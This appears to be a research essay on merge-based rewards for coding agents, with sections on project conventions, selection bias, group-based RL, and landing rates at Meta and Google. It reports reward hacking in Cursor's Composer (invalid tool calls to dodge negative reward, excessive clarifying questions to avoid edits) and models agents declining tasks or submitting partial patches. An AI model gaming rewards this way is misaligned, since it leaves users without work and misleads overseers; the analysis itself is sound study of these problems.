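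The method probably overstates the effect of style in one respect. A request that touches many files has more chances to be inconsistent, so inconsistency correlated strongly with the number of files (0.74). To separate the two, Zou and colleagues removed from the size measures whatever style could predict, which credits the overlap to style. If maintainers dislike large changes, some of that dislike appears in the style estimate. But the measure also treats removing the last tab from a file the same as adding the first one, which could hide part of a real preference for consistency.

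Across these studies, fit with the project predicts merging somewhat better than a universal list of warnings does, though neither predicts much. Nobody has yet compared the two fairly, by computing both for the same pull requests with the same controls for size and author. Some preferences don't belong neatly to either category. In most repositories that had both merged and rejected performance fixes, for example, maintainers preferred fixes that delete code, which looks more like a general standard than a local rule.

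### What reviewers point to

Reviewers' comments show more directly what they object to. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarizes earlier work in which the most common themes in comments on agent pull requests, after functionality, were refactoring, documentation and style. The paper itself studies comments that name existing code outside the change. In one case, an agent edited `swapParent.ts` in the project em, and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched.

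A program found such references in 6.5% of 92,042 reviewer comments on agent requests from 2,034 repositories. It misses many, and its measured error rates suggest the true share is closer to 9% or 10%. In about two-thirds of the confirmed references on agent requests in a validation sample, the reviewer told the contributor to look at, reuse, follow or update the referenced item.

These comments are more common in larger repositories. With each tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds of such a comment rose by about 40% for both agent and human pull requests in the same repositories. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found no robust sign that the increase is steeper for agents. A large codebase has more existing functions to reuse, whoever wrote the change. Agents may still be worse at finding them. The study cites separate research on crewAI in which agents often ignored chances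 to reuse code.

A reward model given only the edited lines of `swapParent.ts` cannot predict the reviewer's comment. It would need the rest of the repository as input, or at least the file with the existing function. The merge label would also not record the objection if the agent switched to that function and the maintainers then merged the change.

### Written instructions for agents

Many repositories now contain instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that coding agents read before they start work. These files most often describe conventions and architecture, so they could give agents some of the knowledge that reviewers otherwise put in comments.

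The evidence that such files help is mixed. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), who found that the files barely changed success on benchmark tasks and made the agents more expensive to run. It also cites Arabat and Sayagh (2026), who found that adding a file raised the merge rate in some projects and lowered it in others.

If tests alone decide success, the benchmark result is weak evidence about conventions. The merge rates are more relevant but harder to interpret. A project might add an instruction file just as it starts giving agents harder tasks, which would lower the merge rate even if the file helped. A bad instruction file could also mislead the agent.

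A project could test whether its instruction file raises the merge rate by hiding the file from the agent on a random half of its tasks. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% would take about 290 tasks in each half. The project could also count how often reviewers object to a broken convention, to see whether the instructions worked as intended.

### Two projects with opposite rules

Suppose Project A's maintainers want repeated logic moved into helper functions, while Project B's maintainers want short fixes written in place because they find that helpers scatter the code. An agent can fix the configuration crash either way, and both versions pass the tests. Each project receives equal numbers of the two versions. The merge rates here are invented.

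| Version of the fix | Project A | Project B | Pooled, half from A | Pooled, 70% from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a helper | 80% | 40% | 60% | 68% |
| Written in place | 40% | 80% | 60% | 52% |

If each project contributes the same number of requests, a reward model without the project as an input can do no better than predict a 60% chance of merging with or without helpers, which gives an AUC of 0.5. If 70% of the requests come from Project A, the model learns to score fixes with helpers higher in both projects. An agent that uses helpers in Project B because of those scores has 40% of its fixes merged there instead of 80%.

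A model that sees the project can predict all four rates, which gives an AUC of 0.71. It can be written as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = u_{\text{project}} + (\beta + \gamma_{\text{project}})\,h,$$

where $h$ is 1 if the fix adds a helper and 0 otherwise. The term $u$ is the project's baseline, $\beta$ is the average effect of a helper across projects, and $\gamma$ is the local departure from that average. In the example, $\beta$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is +1.79 in Project A and −1.79 in Project B. A pooled study would report that helpers don't matter, although both projects have a strong rule.

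A model that knows the project may still not learn the rule. If one project merges 90% of its pull requests and another merges 30%, the model can make much better predictions by learning only $u$. But $u$ doesn't help it choose between two fixes for the same project, because that choice depends only on $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

The reward model and the agent both need access to the project. If the agent can't read Project B's code or rules, it can't determine when to avoid a helper, and accurate rewards will teach it only the choice that is better on average.

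### Whether conventions are part of the job

People who treat the maintainer's decision as the standard would reward the agent for following both projects' rules, because the maintainers have to work with the code afterwards. If an agent duplicates an existing function, someone who fixes a bug in one version may miss the other. The existing function may also handle cases that the new one doesn't, so breaking a convention can also introduce a bug.

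People who prioritize tests can object that a patch may follow every convention and still not work. Training time spent on line length does nothing for correctness, and a broken patch may get past a reviewer more easily if it matches the project's style. Some conventions are also old habits that the maintainers would drop if they started again.

Much of this disagreement goes away for rules that software can check. A formatter can fix tabs and long lines before submission, so a developer has no reason to use a noisy merge label for them. Automated checks can also enforce some written rules, like the ones that raters assessed in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* The merge label is most useful for conventions that are hard to write as a check, such as when to reuse a function, where new code belongs and how much one pull request should cover.

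### Testing on unseen projects

A high AUC on familiar projects doesn't show that a reward model can infer a new project's rules. *Which Pull Requests Get Accepted and Why?* (Dey, 2020) modelled 483,988 pull requests to 4,218 popular JavaScript packages. The model used only features that don't change after submission and had an AUC of 0.89. A version trained only on Bootstrap's earlier pull requests had an AUC of 0.77 on its later ones.

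Part of the drop may come from losing the easy comparisons between strict and permissive packages, though Bootstrap's history is also a much smaller training set. The Bootstrap test shows whether a project's past decisions help predict its later ones. A model could pass it by memorising what Bootstrap tends to accept, which would not help in a repository it had never seen.

A better test would leave whole projects out of the training data and use them to compare three versions of the reward model. One would see only the change, another would see the change plus the project's existing code and contribution rules, and a third would see the change plus the code and rules of a different project in the same language. Each would rank merged requests against unmerged ones from the same project, so that knowing the project's baseline merge rate couldn't help.

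If half the unseen projects follow Project A's rule and half follow Project B's, a model that always scored helpers higher would have an AUC of 0.71 in the first half and 0.29 in the second, averaging 0.5. A model that used each project's own rule would reach 0.71 in both. If a model did equally well when given the wrong project's files, it wouldn't be using the local rule.

Access to the repository could also improve the reward model's predictions by exposing bugs, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. To isolate the effect of conventions, researchers could ask maintainers to choose between two versions of a fix that pass the same tests and differ only in whether they add a helper. The reward model would then have to predict the maintainers' choices both in projects that encourage such helpers and in projects that discourage them.

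## Whether rewarding merges favours small and easy changes

An agent that follows every project convention could still raise its merge rate by choosing work that projects accept more often, such as documentation. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation pull requests and 55% of their performance fixes. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, found almost the same gap in a narrower sample of 7,156 closed pull requests, each with a review or comment from someone other than its author.

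| Type of change | All agent requests | Same mix of agents for each type | Closed requests with outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| New feature | 71% | 69% | 66% |
| Bug fix | 64% | 69% | 66% |
| Performance | 55% | 56% | 55% |

The first two columns come from the per-agent rates of Ehsani and colleagues, who count open requests as unmerged. The second column gives every type of change the same mix of agents, because Codex has most of its requests merged and supplied 66% of the documentation requests but only 54% of the bug fixes. This adjustment cuts the gap between documentation and bug fixes from 20 points to 14 and removes the gap between features and bug fixes.

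Pinna and colleagues call the type of task a dominant factor because acceptance rates differed by 29 points between routine chores (84%) and performance work (55%). But for bug fixes, the gap between agents was even larger, with projects accepting 83% of Codex's pull requests and 46% of Devin's. The acceptance rate for documentation may also reflect lenient review rather than easy work, as they acknowledge. Both studies use AIDev, so they don't independently confirm each other.

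Performance changes seem harder to get merged, whether an agent or a human writes them. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports merge rates for performance pull requests of 57% for agents and 65% for humans. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) reports a rate of 83% for closed human pull requests across all types of change, although the two studies may treat open requests differently.

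The ranking of task types by acceptance rate varies between settings. In *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026), bug fixes were among the most accepted changes in Android projects, at 75%, while acceptance in iOS projects hardly varied by type. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that narrowly defined tasks generally had higher merge rates in Python projects, but this advantage shrank in the last quarter of each project's period of agent use.

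### Size, with the agent and the project held fixed

Unmerged agent requests tend to be larger than merged ones, but not by much. In the data from Ehsani and colleagues, if one unmerged and one merged request are picked at random, the unmerged one changes more lines about 58% of the time. They interpret their regression as showing a 1% fall in the odds of a merge for each extra line, but their coefficient implies a fall of about 0.3% for every thousand lines. Neither figure is a good guide, because request sizes span several orders of magnitude and a few enormous changes can dominate a model that counts single lines. Tsay and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring size on a logarithmic scale, and they found that larger human requests had lower odds of a merge.

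Results differ for other measures of size. Pham and Ghaleb found no significant association between merging and the number of files or directories changed, but each extra commit was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging. Their model doesn't account for which agent wrote the pull request. Yoshioka and colleagues modelled agents separately and found that extra commits were associated with higher odds for Codex and Copilot.

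An association pooled across agents can even have the wrong sign, as it does for the "Co-Authored-By" line. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, found that projects merged requests with this line 26 percentage points less often than other agent requests. But projects merged them 41 points more often among Copilot's requests alone, and 34 points more often among Devin's. Comparing requests within the same repository cut Devin's gap to 2 points. Also excluding single-commit requests cut Copilot's gap to 5 points, which could easily be chance. Concluding that maintainers prefer small changes requires the same checks.

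*Merged, Not Measured* found that the median merged performance fix changed 90 lines and the median rejected one 159. The difference held within Copilot's fixes (110 lines against 196) but not within Codex's or Devin's. In the study's 40 matched pairs, the merged fix was the smaller one 23 times. That result is consistent with chance but also with a true rate of 71%, so the pairs can't rule out a real preference for smaller fixes. Size remained a significant predictor of merging in the study's full regression, which includes the agent and the repository's history.

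Projects also differ in the size of the changes they receive. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that differences between repositories explained a larger share of the variation in size for agent requests than for human ones, by 10 percentage points. If stricter projects receive larger changes, pooled data will show a penalty for size even if no maintainer takes size into account. The evidence therefore points to a modest preference for small changes in some settings and a clearer preference for certain types of work.

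### Four stages of selection

These rates describe only the changes that reached a decision, so they may reflect selection effects, which are distortions that arise because only some changes are attempted, submitted, reviewed or decided. Each of those stages can change how size and difficulty relate to merging.

Developers choose which tasks to give an agent. Among merged requests from the same developers, Watanabe and colleagues found that 18.8% of those written with Claude Code involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the others. Refactoring (24.9% against 14.9%) and documentation (22.1% against 14.0%) were also more common with Claude Code, while bug fixes and features were about equally common. The sample contains only merged work, so the differences could partly come from what projects accept. Across five agents, Pham and Ghaleb found that features made up 43% of agent requests and 28%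 of human ones, so developers don't simply keep the hard work for themselves. They may still give agents the easier features, since a label such as "feature" doesn't separate easy ones from hard ones.

Developers can also choose which results to submit. A developer running Codex can discard a failed attempt before anyone else sees it, whereas Copilot often opens its pull request while the work is unfinished. Yu and colleagues found that 54.5% of Copilot's 528 pull requests without a co-author credit had titles marking them as work in progress. Removing those raised the group's merge rate from 6.2% to 13.3%. If developers discard more failures on large tasks than on small ones, the large changes they do submit will be unusually good, and the merge record would understate how much harder large tasks are for the agent.

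*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that whether a request drew any review or comment depended mostly on the repository. Restricting a dataset to reviewed requests can therefore change which projects it represents and how good each agent appears. Copilot's merge rate is 43% in the full curated data but 68% in the sample of reviewed requests used by Pinna and colleagues, while Codex's is 83% in the full data and 78% in the sample. The sample also leaves out open requests and projects without one of two permissive licences, so the restriction to reviewed requests is only part of the reason for these differences.

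Finally, a request has to be decided before the data collection ends. The last closure in AIDev's curated version 3 data came less than four hours after the last request opened, so the newest requests had almost no time to be decided. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* applied the same cutoff to human requests and reclassified 8.1% of the resolved ones as open.

An early cutoff inflates the merge rate, because projects take longer to reject a change than to merge it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, projects merged 57% of the performance fixes they decided on. They made 49% of the merges but only 22% of the rejections within an hour of the request opening. Counting only the decisions made in that hour would give a merge rate of about 75%, and counting those made within a week would still give about 63%. Treating every undecided request as a failure instead understates the merge rate, and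 penalises any type of change that takes longer to review.

### A merge reward and the value of the work

Even with a complete record, the reward would not reflect how much a change is worth, because a merge counts as 1 whether the project gains a corrected typo or a new storage system. In this invented example, an agent can make either a small change or a large one worth five times as much to the project.

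| | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a merge | 80% | 50% |
| Value to the project if merged | 1 | 5 |
| Average merge reward | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expected value | 0.8 | 2.5 |

An agent trained on merges learns to make the small change, even though the large one has about three times the expected value. The large change is the better choice unless its chance of being merged falls below 16%.

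Small changes can be the better choice if they are much quicker to make. An agent that can make four independent small changes in the time it takes to make the large one produces an expected value of 3.2, compared with 2.5 for the large change. The project may also reasonably prefer small changes if a large one requires more review time per unit of value. The merge reward doesn't account for the time spent making or reviewing changes, so it favours the small change whether or not that is the better use of time.

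### Comparing attempts at the same task

Group-based reinforcement learning removes part of the bias, because it subtracts a task's average reward from the reward for each attempt at it. If projects merge 80% of attempts at a documentation task and 50% of attempts at a performance task, the average reward after this subtraction is zero for both, so the agent gains nothing from having received the easier task.

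How much the model can learn still depends on the task's difficulty. If each attempt at a hard task has a 2% chance of being merged, 85% of groups of eight attempts will contain no merged attempt to compare with the others. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one response, which was to include harder tasks more often in the later stages of training its coding model. Cursor judged difficulty by signs such as how many steps the model took and how much it wrote while reasoning.

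When rewards are compared among attempts at the same task, the agent can also gain by doing only part of it. For example, an issue might require a program to handle configuration files that are empty, damaged or missing. A minimal patch that handles only empty files might have an 80% chance of being merged, and a complete patch a 50% chance, because it gives the reviewer more to object to. If half the attempts are of each kind, the average reward is 0.65. Minimal patches average 0.15 above that and complete ones 0.15 below, so training favours the minimal patch.

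Some versions of the method can magnify such a slight preference, because they divide each difference by the group's standard deviation. If four working patches receive rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, with the last losing a hundredth of a point for its length, that patch gets a weight of −1.73 after the division, the same as it would get with a reward of 0. Cursor leaves out this step because it gives too much weight to small differences in behaviour when all the attempts are equally correct.

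How the developer scores an attempt that produces no pull request determines whether the agent gains by declining a task. If a merge scores 1 and everything else scores 0, declining never beats submitting. Some developers may want to penalise refused pull requests to discourage bad submissions. If a merge scores 1, a refused pull request −1 and no submission 0, the agent does better by declining any task with less than a 50% chance of a merge. If the large change above had a 40% chance, submitting it would score −0.2 on average, so the agent would learn to decline it and give up an expected value of 2.0.

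### Composer's broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Cursor has described this kind of avoidance in Composer, its editor's coding model, which was rewarded based on users' responses rather than merges. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can use those responses to release an updated version about every five hours.

Cursor's Composer model acts through tool calls, which are structured commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model came to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Training probably made ordinary failures less common without discouraging invalid calls, so these calls appeared in a growing share of attempts at hard tasks. Cursor corrected this by counting examples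 with invalid calls as negative.

The other case is harder to correct because the behaviour, asking clarifying questions, is right when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model received no penalty for code it didn't write. It began to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too many. According to Jackson and colleagues, the share of interactions with edits would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

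Jackson and colleagues don't report how often either behaviour occurred, and they had an interest in presenting the problems as solved. But a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product, and both behaviours follow directly from the scoring rules they describe. They argue that such behaviour is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who want work done will not tolerate a model that avoids it.

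That protection would be weaker for merges. Most of Composer's users respond within an hour, while a maintainer may take days. If no pull request arrives, the maintainer may also not know that an agent declined the task. A developer who trains on merges would therefore need to record every task the agent receives and track the share that ends in a submission.

### Corrections and their assumptions

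Multiplying the merge reward by the value of the change would fix the invented example, since the rewards would become 0.8 and 2.5. But value is hard to measure. Lines changed would be a poor measure because an agent can add unnecessary code. A maintainer could rate each issue's importance before the agent starts, so that the agent can't influence the rating. But every attempt at the issue would get the same rating, so it wouldn't distinguish a minimal patch from a complete one. To distinguish them, the developer needs a list of requirements, preferably with tests, and must scale the reward by the share that the merged change meets. If the complete configuration patch meets all three requirements and the minimal one meets one, their average rewards become 0.50 and 0.27.

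Inverse-probability weighting deals with changes missing from the record. It gives each decided request a weight of one divided by the chance that a request of its type would be decided in time. Take 100 small and 100 large requests with merge rates of 80% and 50%, so the true overall rate is 65%. By the cutoff, projects have decided 80% of the small requests and 40% of the large ones:

| | Decided | Merged | Weight | Weighted merges |
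|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80 | 64 | 1.25 | 80 |
| Large | 40 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |

The unweighted merge rate is 84 out of 120, or 70%. The weighted rate is 130 out of 200, which recovers the correct 65%.

This works only if every type of change has some chance of being decided and the developer estimates those chances accurately. Weighting cannot make up for tasks that nobody gives to an agent. A small error in the estimate matters a great deal when the chance is low, because a label with a 1% chance is weighted 100 times.

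The remaining assumption is that, among requests of the same type, whether a project decides in time is unrelated to what it decides. This is the least plausible assumption here, since rejections of performance fixes took much longer than merges, which suggests that the two are often related. Suppose projects had decided 30 of the 50 large requests they would eventually merge, but only 10 of the 50 they would reject. The 40 decided requests would still each get a weight of 2.5, but the estimated merge rate for large changes would be 75% instead of 50%. Waiting longer for decisions is more reliable. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* checked its main result on requests with at least 30 days of follow-up, and a developer could impose the same delay on training labels.

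Weighting also can't correct the reward's bias toward small changes. With perfect data, a small change still earns 0.8 and a large one 0.5.

A penalty for not attempting a task addresses the avoidance seen in Composer, but too large a penalty encourages bad submissions. If a merge scores 1, a rejected pull request scores -0.25 and declining the task scores 0, the agent gains by submitting whenever it has more than a 20% chance of a merge. If declining also scores -0.25, the agent gains by submitting any change that has a chance of being merged, however small. Reviewers would then receive many hopeless changes and be less likely to get to the good ones.

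Clarifying questions need separate treatment. In Cursor's internal benchmark, taken from its engineers' own sessions, the median task description is only 390 characters. A flat penalty for questions would teach an agent to guess what such a description means. The agent's developer could instead wait for someone to answer, let the agent finish, and score the work with a small deduction for that person's time.

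### Small changes as good practice

Many programmers would object that an agent should learn to prefer small changes. A reviewer can understand a short change more fully, and a project can undo it more easily if something breaks. Watanabe and colleagues found that size was among the reasons agents' pull requests were rejected. A maintainer who refuses a sprawling change and asks for smaller ones gives the agent useful feedback about how to contribute.

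The objection is sound when the agent divides a large task into small parts and completes them all. If the large change consists of five parts that are each useful alone, worth 1 and 80% likely to be merged, submitting them separately has an expected value of 4.0, compared with 2.5 for a single request. If the parts are useful only together, the expected value of submitting them separately is 1.6, because the chance that all five merge is $0.8^5$, or 33%, assuming independent outcomes. The average merge reward is 0.8 per request in both cases, and it would also be 0.8 if the agent submitted only the easiest part.

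A developer can attach the reward to the issue instead of to each pull request, which encourages the agent to split its work into smaller requests without encouraging it to leave part of the issue unfinished. The agent would receive the full reward once the project has merged everything the issue requires, however many requests that takes. The reward would come later and less often, and someone would have to judge when the issue is complete.

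Test-based rewards can also favour small changes if the tasks are small. According to Cursor, the median reference solution changes 7 to 10 lines in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual counterpart, compared with 181 lines in Cursor's own benchmark. But the tests stay the same however much of the task the agent attempts, so a patch that handles one of three required cases fails if the tests cover all three. A maintainer may merge the same patch as an improvement and leave the issue open.

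A project could test whether a series of small pull requests resolves large issues better than a single pull request does. It would randomly assign each of its larger issues to one approach or the other, instruct the agent accordingly, and record after 60 days whether the issue was resolved and how much time reviewers had spent. About 170 issues in each group would be enough to detect a rise in the share resolved from 50% to 65%. If the series resolved more issues for the same review time, the preference for small changes would be worth teaching. If it produced more merges but resolved fewer issues, rewarding merges would teach the agent to leave work unfinished.

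## Landing rates of machine-written changes at Meta and Google

GitHub's record covers only the changes that somebody chose to submit. A company that runs its own coding agent can also record which tasks the agent received, which attempts failed the tests and which patches no engineer saw. Meta and Google have both published figures from such systems. Many of these figures resemble a landing rate, which is the share of a stated number of machine-written changes that enter the company's main codebase.

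### How a change lands

Each company keeps most of its code in a shared repository. An engineer who wants to edit it proposes a change, which Meta calls a diff and Google a changelist, and which works much like a pull request. For a machine-written change, the full sequence is:

1. An agent generates a patch.
2. The patch passes automatic checks.
3. The system shows it to an engineer.
4. The engineer reviews it.
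5. The engineer approves it, sometimes after editing it.
6. Someone submits it to the shared codebase.
7. Nobody withdraws it soon afterwards.

"Landed" usually refers to the sixth step, but a landing rate depends on all the earlier ones, so a low rate could mean bad code, busy reviewers or a filter that lets too much through. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) instead describes landing as running the change in production, which can happen some time after submission. A change that engineers withdraw during a gradual rollout would count as landed in the usual sense but not in this one.

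### One set of counts, several rates

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that repairs failing tests at Meta. When a test fails in code that has already landed, a rule-based program looks for the change that broke the test and files a task for the engineer responsible. The agent, built on Meta's Llama models, then reads the code, edits it and reruns the test.

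Before the system publishes a fix for review, the broken test must pass, a language model must judge the patch acceptable, and a wider set of builds and tests must succeed. The team that owns the test then reviews the fix. Between February and April 2025, the system published 1,589 fixes. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and landed 405.

| Starting number | Count | Share landed |
|---|---|---|
| Failures attempted (rough estimate) | at least 3,760 | at most 11% |
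| Fixes published | 1,589 | 25.5% |
| Fixes reviewed | 1,285 | 31.5% |

The first row is an estimate because Maddila and colleagues don't report how many failures the agent attempted. On a benchmark of 123 past failures, the version they chose for production fixed 42.3% in a single run. At that rate, it would need about 3,760 attempts to produce 1,589 fixes, and more if later checks removed some fixes. The estimate is rough because the benchmark contains only failures that a person had fixed without changing the tests. The paper's abstract calls the 1,589 fixes "generated", so a reader could mistake the 25.5% for the share of all attempts that landed.

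The two lower rows differ because engineers never reviewed 304 fixes. If they had landed those at the same 31.5% rate, the total would have risen from 405 to about 501. That estimate is probably too high, because engineers may have ignored fixes that looked wrong or that they no longer needed.

### Fixes for review comments

Another Meta system writes patches in response to code review comments. If a reviewer asks for a check that a value exists, for example, the system proposes the edit and the change's author decides whether to use it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of patches that change authors applied, both as a share of the comments that a classifier judged actionable (calling for an edit) and as a share of the patches the system showed. The system showed a patch only if it passed builds, tests and style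 checks or had the reviewer's explicit approval.

| Model | Applied, out of actionable comments | Applied, out of patches shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 2,900 examples | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 64,000 examples | 19.8% | 28.7% |

The larger set of examples raised the first rate by 3.6 percentage points, but the rise in the second was not statistically significant. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the share of actionable comments for which the system showed a patch. That share rose from 59% to 69%, although Maddila and colleagues suspect that the system showed a similar number of patches with both Llama models. The better model seems to have helped mainly by producing more patches that were fit to show, which the second rate does not measure. The models ran one after the other, not in a randomised comparison, so other changes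 at the company could have contributed.

An applied patch may never land, because the author can later abandon the whole change. The count includes patches that authors accepted with a button and patches whose exact text appeared in the committed code. It misses patches that an author pasted in and then reworked.

An application rate also leaves out the extra work for reviewers. In a randomised trial, showing the patches to reviewers as well as authors increased time in review by 5.5%, because reviewers felt obliged to check the machine's code too. When Meta collapsed the patches in the reviewers' view, a second trial found no significant slowdown. Authors applied about 10.5% of patches for actionable comments in both trials, so the slowdown could not be seen in that rate.

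Maddila and colleagues also compare their results with those of an earlier Google system for the same task. At Google, authors applied 15% of the patches in which the model was confident and 22% of those that a reviewer had approved. Meta's figures are higher but use different denominators, and Maddila and colleagues don't claim their system is better.

### Tests that had already passed three filters

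An older Meta system had a high acceptance rate after strict filtering. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system used language models to add tests to existing, human-written test classes. Each new test had to build, pass five times in a row, and exercise code that the existing tests missed.

In an evaluation on two Instagram products, 75% of the generated tests built, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. At events where engineers set aside time to write tests, they accepted 73% of the system's recommendations. If the filters removed the same share of tests at those events, engineers accepted about 18% of all the generated tests.

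The filters can also discard new tests that find real bugs. The system can't distinguish a test that fails because of a bug in the code from one that fails because the test itself is wrong, so it deletes every test that fails. No engineer sees these tests, so they don't count against the 73%.

### Google's code migrations

Google's papers on migrations mostly measure how much of the finished work came from a model. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies a project to convert IDs from 32 to 64 bits so that products don't run out of them for new users or other items. A model edited the relevant files, and the system discarded any edit that changed only spacing, broke the build or failed a test. A developer then checked the result, corrected it where necessary and sent it to the engineers who owned the code.

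Over twelve months, three developers submitted 595 changes, which 306 people reviewed.

| How the change was written | Changes submitted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By the model alone | 214 | 36% |
| By the model, then edited by a developer | 229 | 38% |
| By a developer alone | 152 | 26% |

The model started 443 of the 595 submitted changes, or 74%. This isn't a landing rate, because it leaves out any changes that the model started but developers discarded. The counts are more useful for measuring how often people corrected the model. Developers edited 52% of the 443 changes before submission.

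Nikolov and colleagues describe a similar conversion at Google Ads and report that the model wrote 80% of the modifications in landed changes. They measured this in characters, by comparing the first version of each change with the one that landed. Ziftci and colleagues put the model's share of edited characters at 69%. The papers may cover different changes or periods, so their figures may not be directly comparable, even though both describe similar work at one company.

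Nikolov and colleagues report that about 87% of the generated code landed unchanged in another project, which moved old tests to a newer version of the JUnit testing library. The model updated 5,359 files in three months. The tests' owners reviewed the changes, and the migration team limited how many it sent each week to avoid overwhelming them. The high figure is plausible because the task was repetitive and the instructions could list most of the edits needed. It is weak evidence of how often the same model would fix an unfamiliar bug.

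### How filtering raises the rate

A company can raise its landing rate by withholding patches that engineers would probably reject. Let $s$ be the share of generated patches that are good, $g$ the chance that a filter passes a good patch, and $h$ the chance that it passes a bad one. The share of good patches among those that engineers see is

$$\frac{s\,g}{s\,g + (1-s)\,h}.$$

This is higher than $s$ whenever the filter passes good patches more often than bad ones. But the filter can't increase the number of good patches, because it only removes patches.

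Meta's test of the judge in its test-repair system is an example. Engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches and found 57 acceptable. The judge rejected 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches and 11 of the acceptable ones, so $s$ was 0.23, $g$ was 0.81 and $h$ was 0.61. Of the 161 patches that remained, 46 were acceptable. The share of acceptable patches rose from 23% to 29%, although the agent had written the same code and engineers would see 11 fewer good fixes. (The paper's table of precision and recall agrees with these counts only if its two rows are swapped.)

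Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, tested stricter filters at Google on 174 bugs that people had reported. Their agent made 20 attempts at each bug. The first filter, abstention, reads the bug report before any repair begins and skips the bug if a model thinks the agent is more likely to fail than succeed. The second, validation, checks the finished patch in several steps:

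1. The system removes patches that break the build or existing tests.
2. A model reads the bug report and the original code, then writes a description of what a correct fix should do.
3. The model compares the patch with that description, decides whether it fixes the bug and assigns a confidence score.

The system can show every patch that receives a positive verdict or only the highest-scoring ones. The table gives the success rate when the system picks one remaining attempt at random for each bug, and the number of working fixes this would produce.

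| Filters | Bugs left | Success rate | Expected working fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% | 8 |
| Abstention, then any positive verdict | 33 | 29% | 10 |
| Abstention, then the top quarter of scores | 25 | 35% | 9 |
| Abstention, then the top tenth of scores | 12 | 53% | 6 |

The strictest combination raises the success rate almost fivefold but cuts the expected number of working fixes by about two-thirds. Success means passing a test the agent hadn't seen, so 53% is not a landing rate. But if engineers landed exactly the patches that worked, the landing rate would rise just as much.

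Validation makes one real improvement, which is to help the system choose among the agent's patches. When the agent has made several attempts at the same bug, removing the bad ones makes a randomly chosen survivor more likely to work. This is why the number of expected fixes rises from 8 to 10 in the third row, even though the agent is no better at writing patches.

Part of the gain from abstention comes from selecting clearer tasks. The reports the system accepted averaged 1,239 characters and 5.3 words that looked like names from the code, compared with 772 characters and 3.0 such words for the reports it skipped. Validation also filters out many patches that pass the hidden test. The system would show 54% of these patches if it required only a positive verdict, and 16% if it required a score in the top tenth.

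These losses may be worth accepting. Without filters, a Google engineer would have to review about nine attempts for each working fix, compared with about two under the strictest setting. Cambronero and colleagues argue that a stream of bad patches wastes time and erodes trust in the tool. A company can reasonably prefer six fixes that engineers read to twenty that they ignore, but the higher landing rate is then a result of both the agent and the filter.

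The researchers also tested validation on 198 bugs from a live deployment, all crashes caused by a Java program trying to use a missing value. Showing only the patches with scores in the top tenth raised the acceptance rate from 38% to 62%. This rate is closer to a landing rate because code owners judged some of the patches. The researchers judged the rest, and they acknowledge that an owner might have decided differently.

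Filtering also complicates training. If a developer uses only the patches that engineers saw, the agent gets no feedback on the rest. If the developer counts every withheld patch as a failure, the agent learns to satisfy the filter even where it is wrong. In Meta's test, the judge rejected 83 patches, of which 11 (13%) were acceptable.

### Whether the company's label is cleaner

The main advantage of a company's record is that it can separate unreviewed changes from rejected ones. At Meta, about 81% of the test repairs were reviewed, and 31.5% of those reviewed landed. A public merge record would often show only the overall landing rate, 25.5%. A developer with Meta's records could leave the 304 unreviewed fixes out of the negative examples.

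The same agent also writes every fix, so a model trained on the outcomes can't raise its score by recognising trusted contributors. Merging unread work is harder than on GitHub. Maddila and colleagues write that engineers at Meta can't skip code review, and that half of all reviews finish within about 2.5 hours. But even paid engineers left 19% of the test repairs unreviewed, and some said they didn't know the code well enough to judge them.

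It is less clear that engineers want the tasks done. In the test-repair study, Maddila and colleagues classified 100 comments from engineers, and 47 concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that failed intermittently without a fault in the code. The comments weren't a random sample of rejected fixes, so the share of rejections with these causes may not be 47%. But they suggest that duplicate work, a common reason for closing pull requests on GitHub, is also common inside a company.

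Meta responded by confirming each failure before the agent started and withholding the agent's fix if an engineer had already attached one to the task. Both steps should raise the landing rate without improving the agent's code.

Engineers' edits can make the label overstate or understate the value of the agent's work. Another 19 of the 100 comments described partly correct but useful fixes. Some engineers landed an imperfect fix because it was better than the existing code, which gives the agent full credit for incomplete work. Others used the agent's patch to find the fault and then wrote their own solution. The agent's patch would then count as a failure, even though it saved the engineer time. Nikolov and colleagues make a similar point about migrations, so they measure success by the total time saved instead of the share of generated code that lands.

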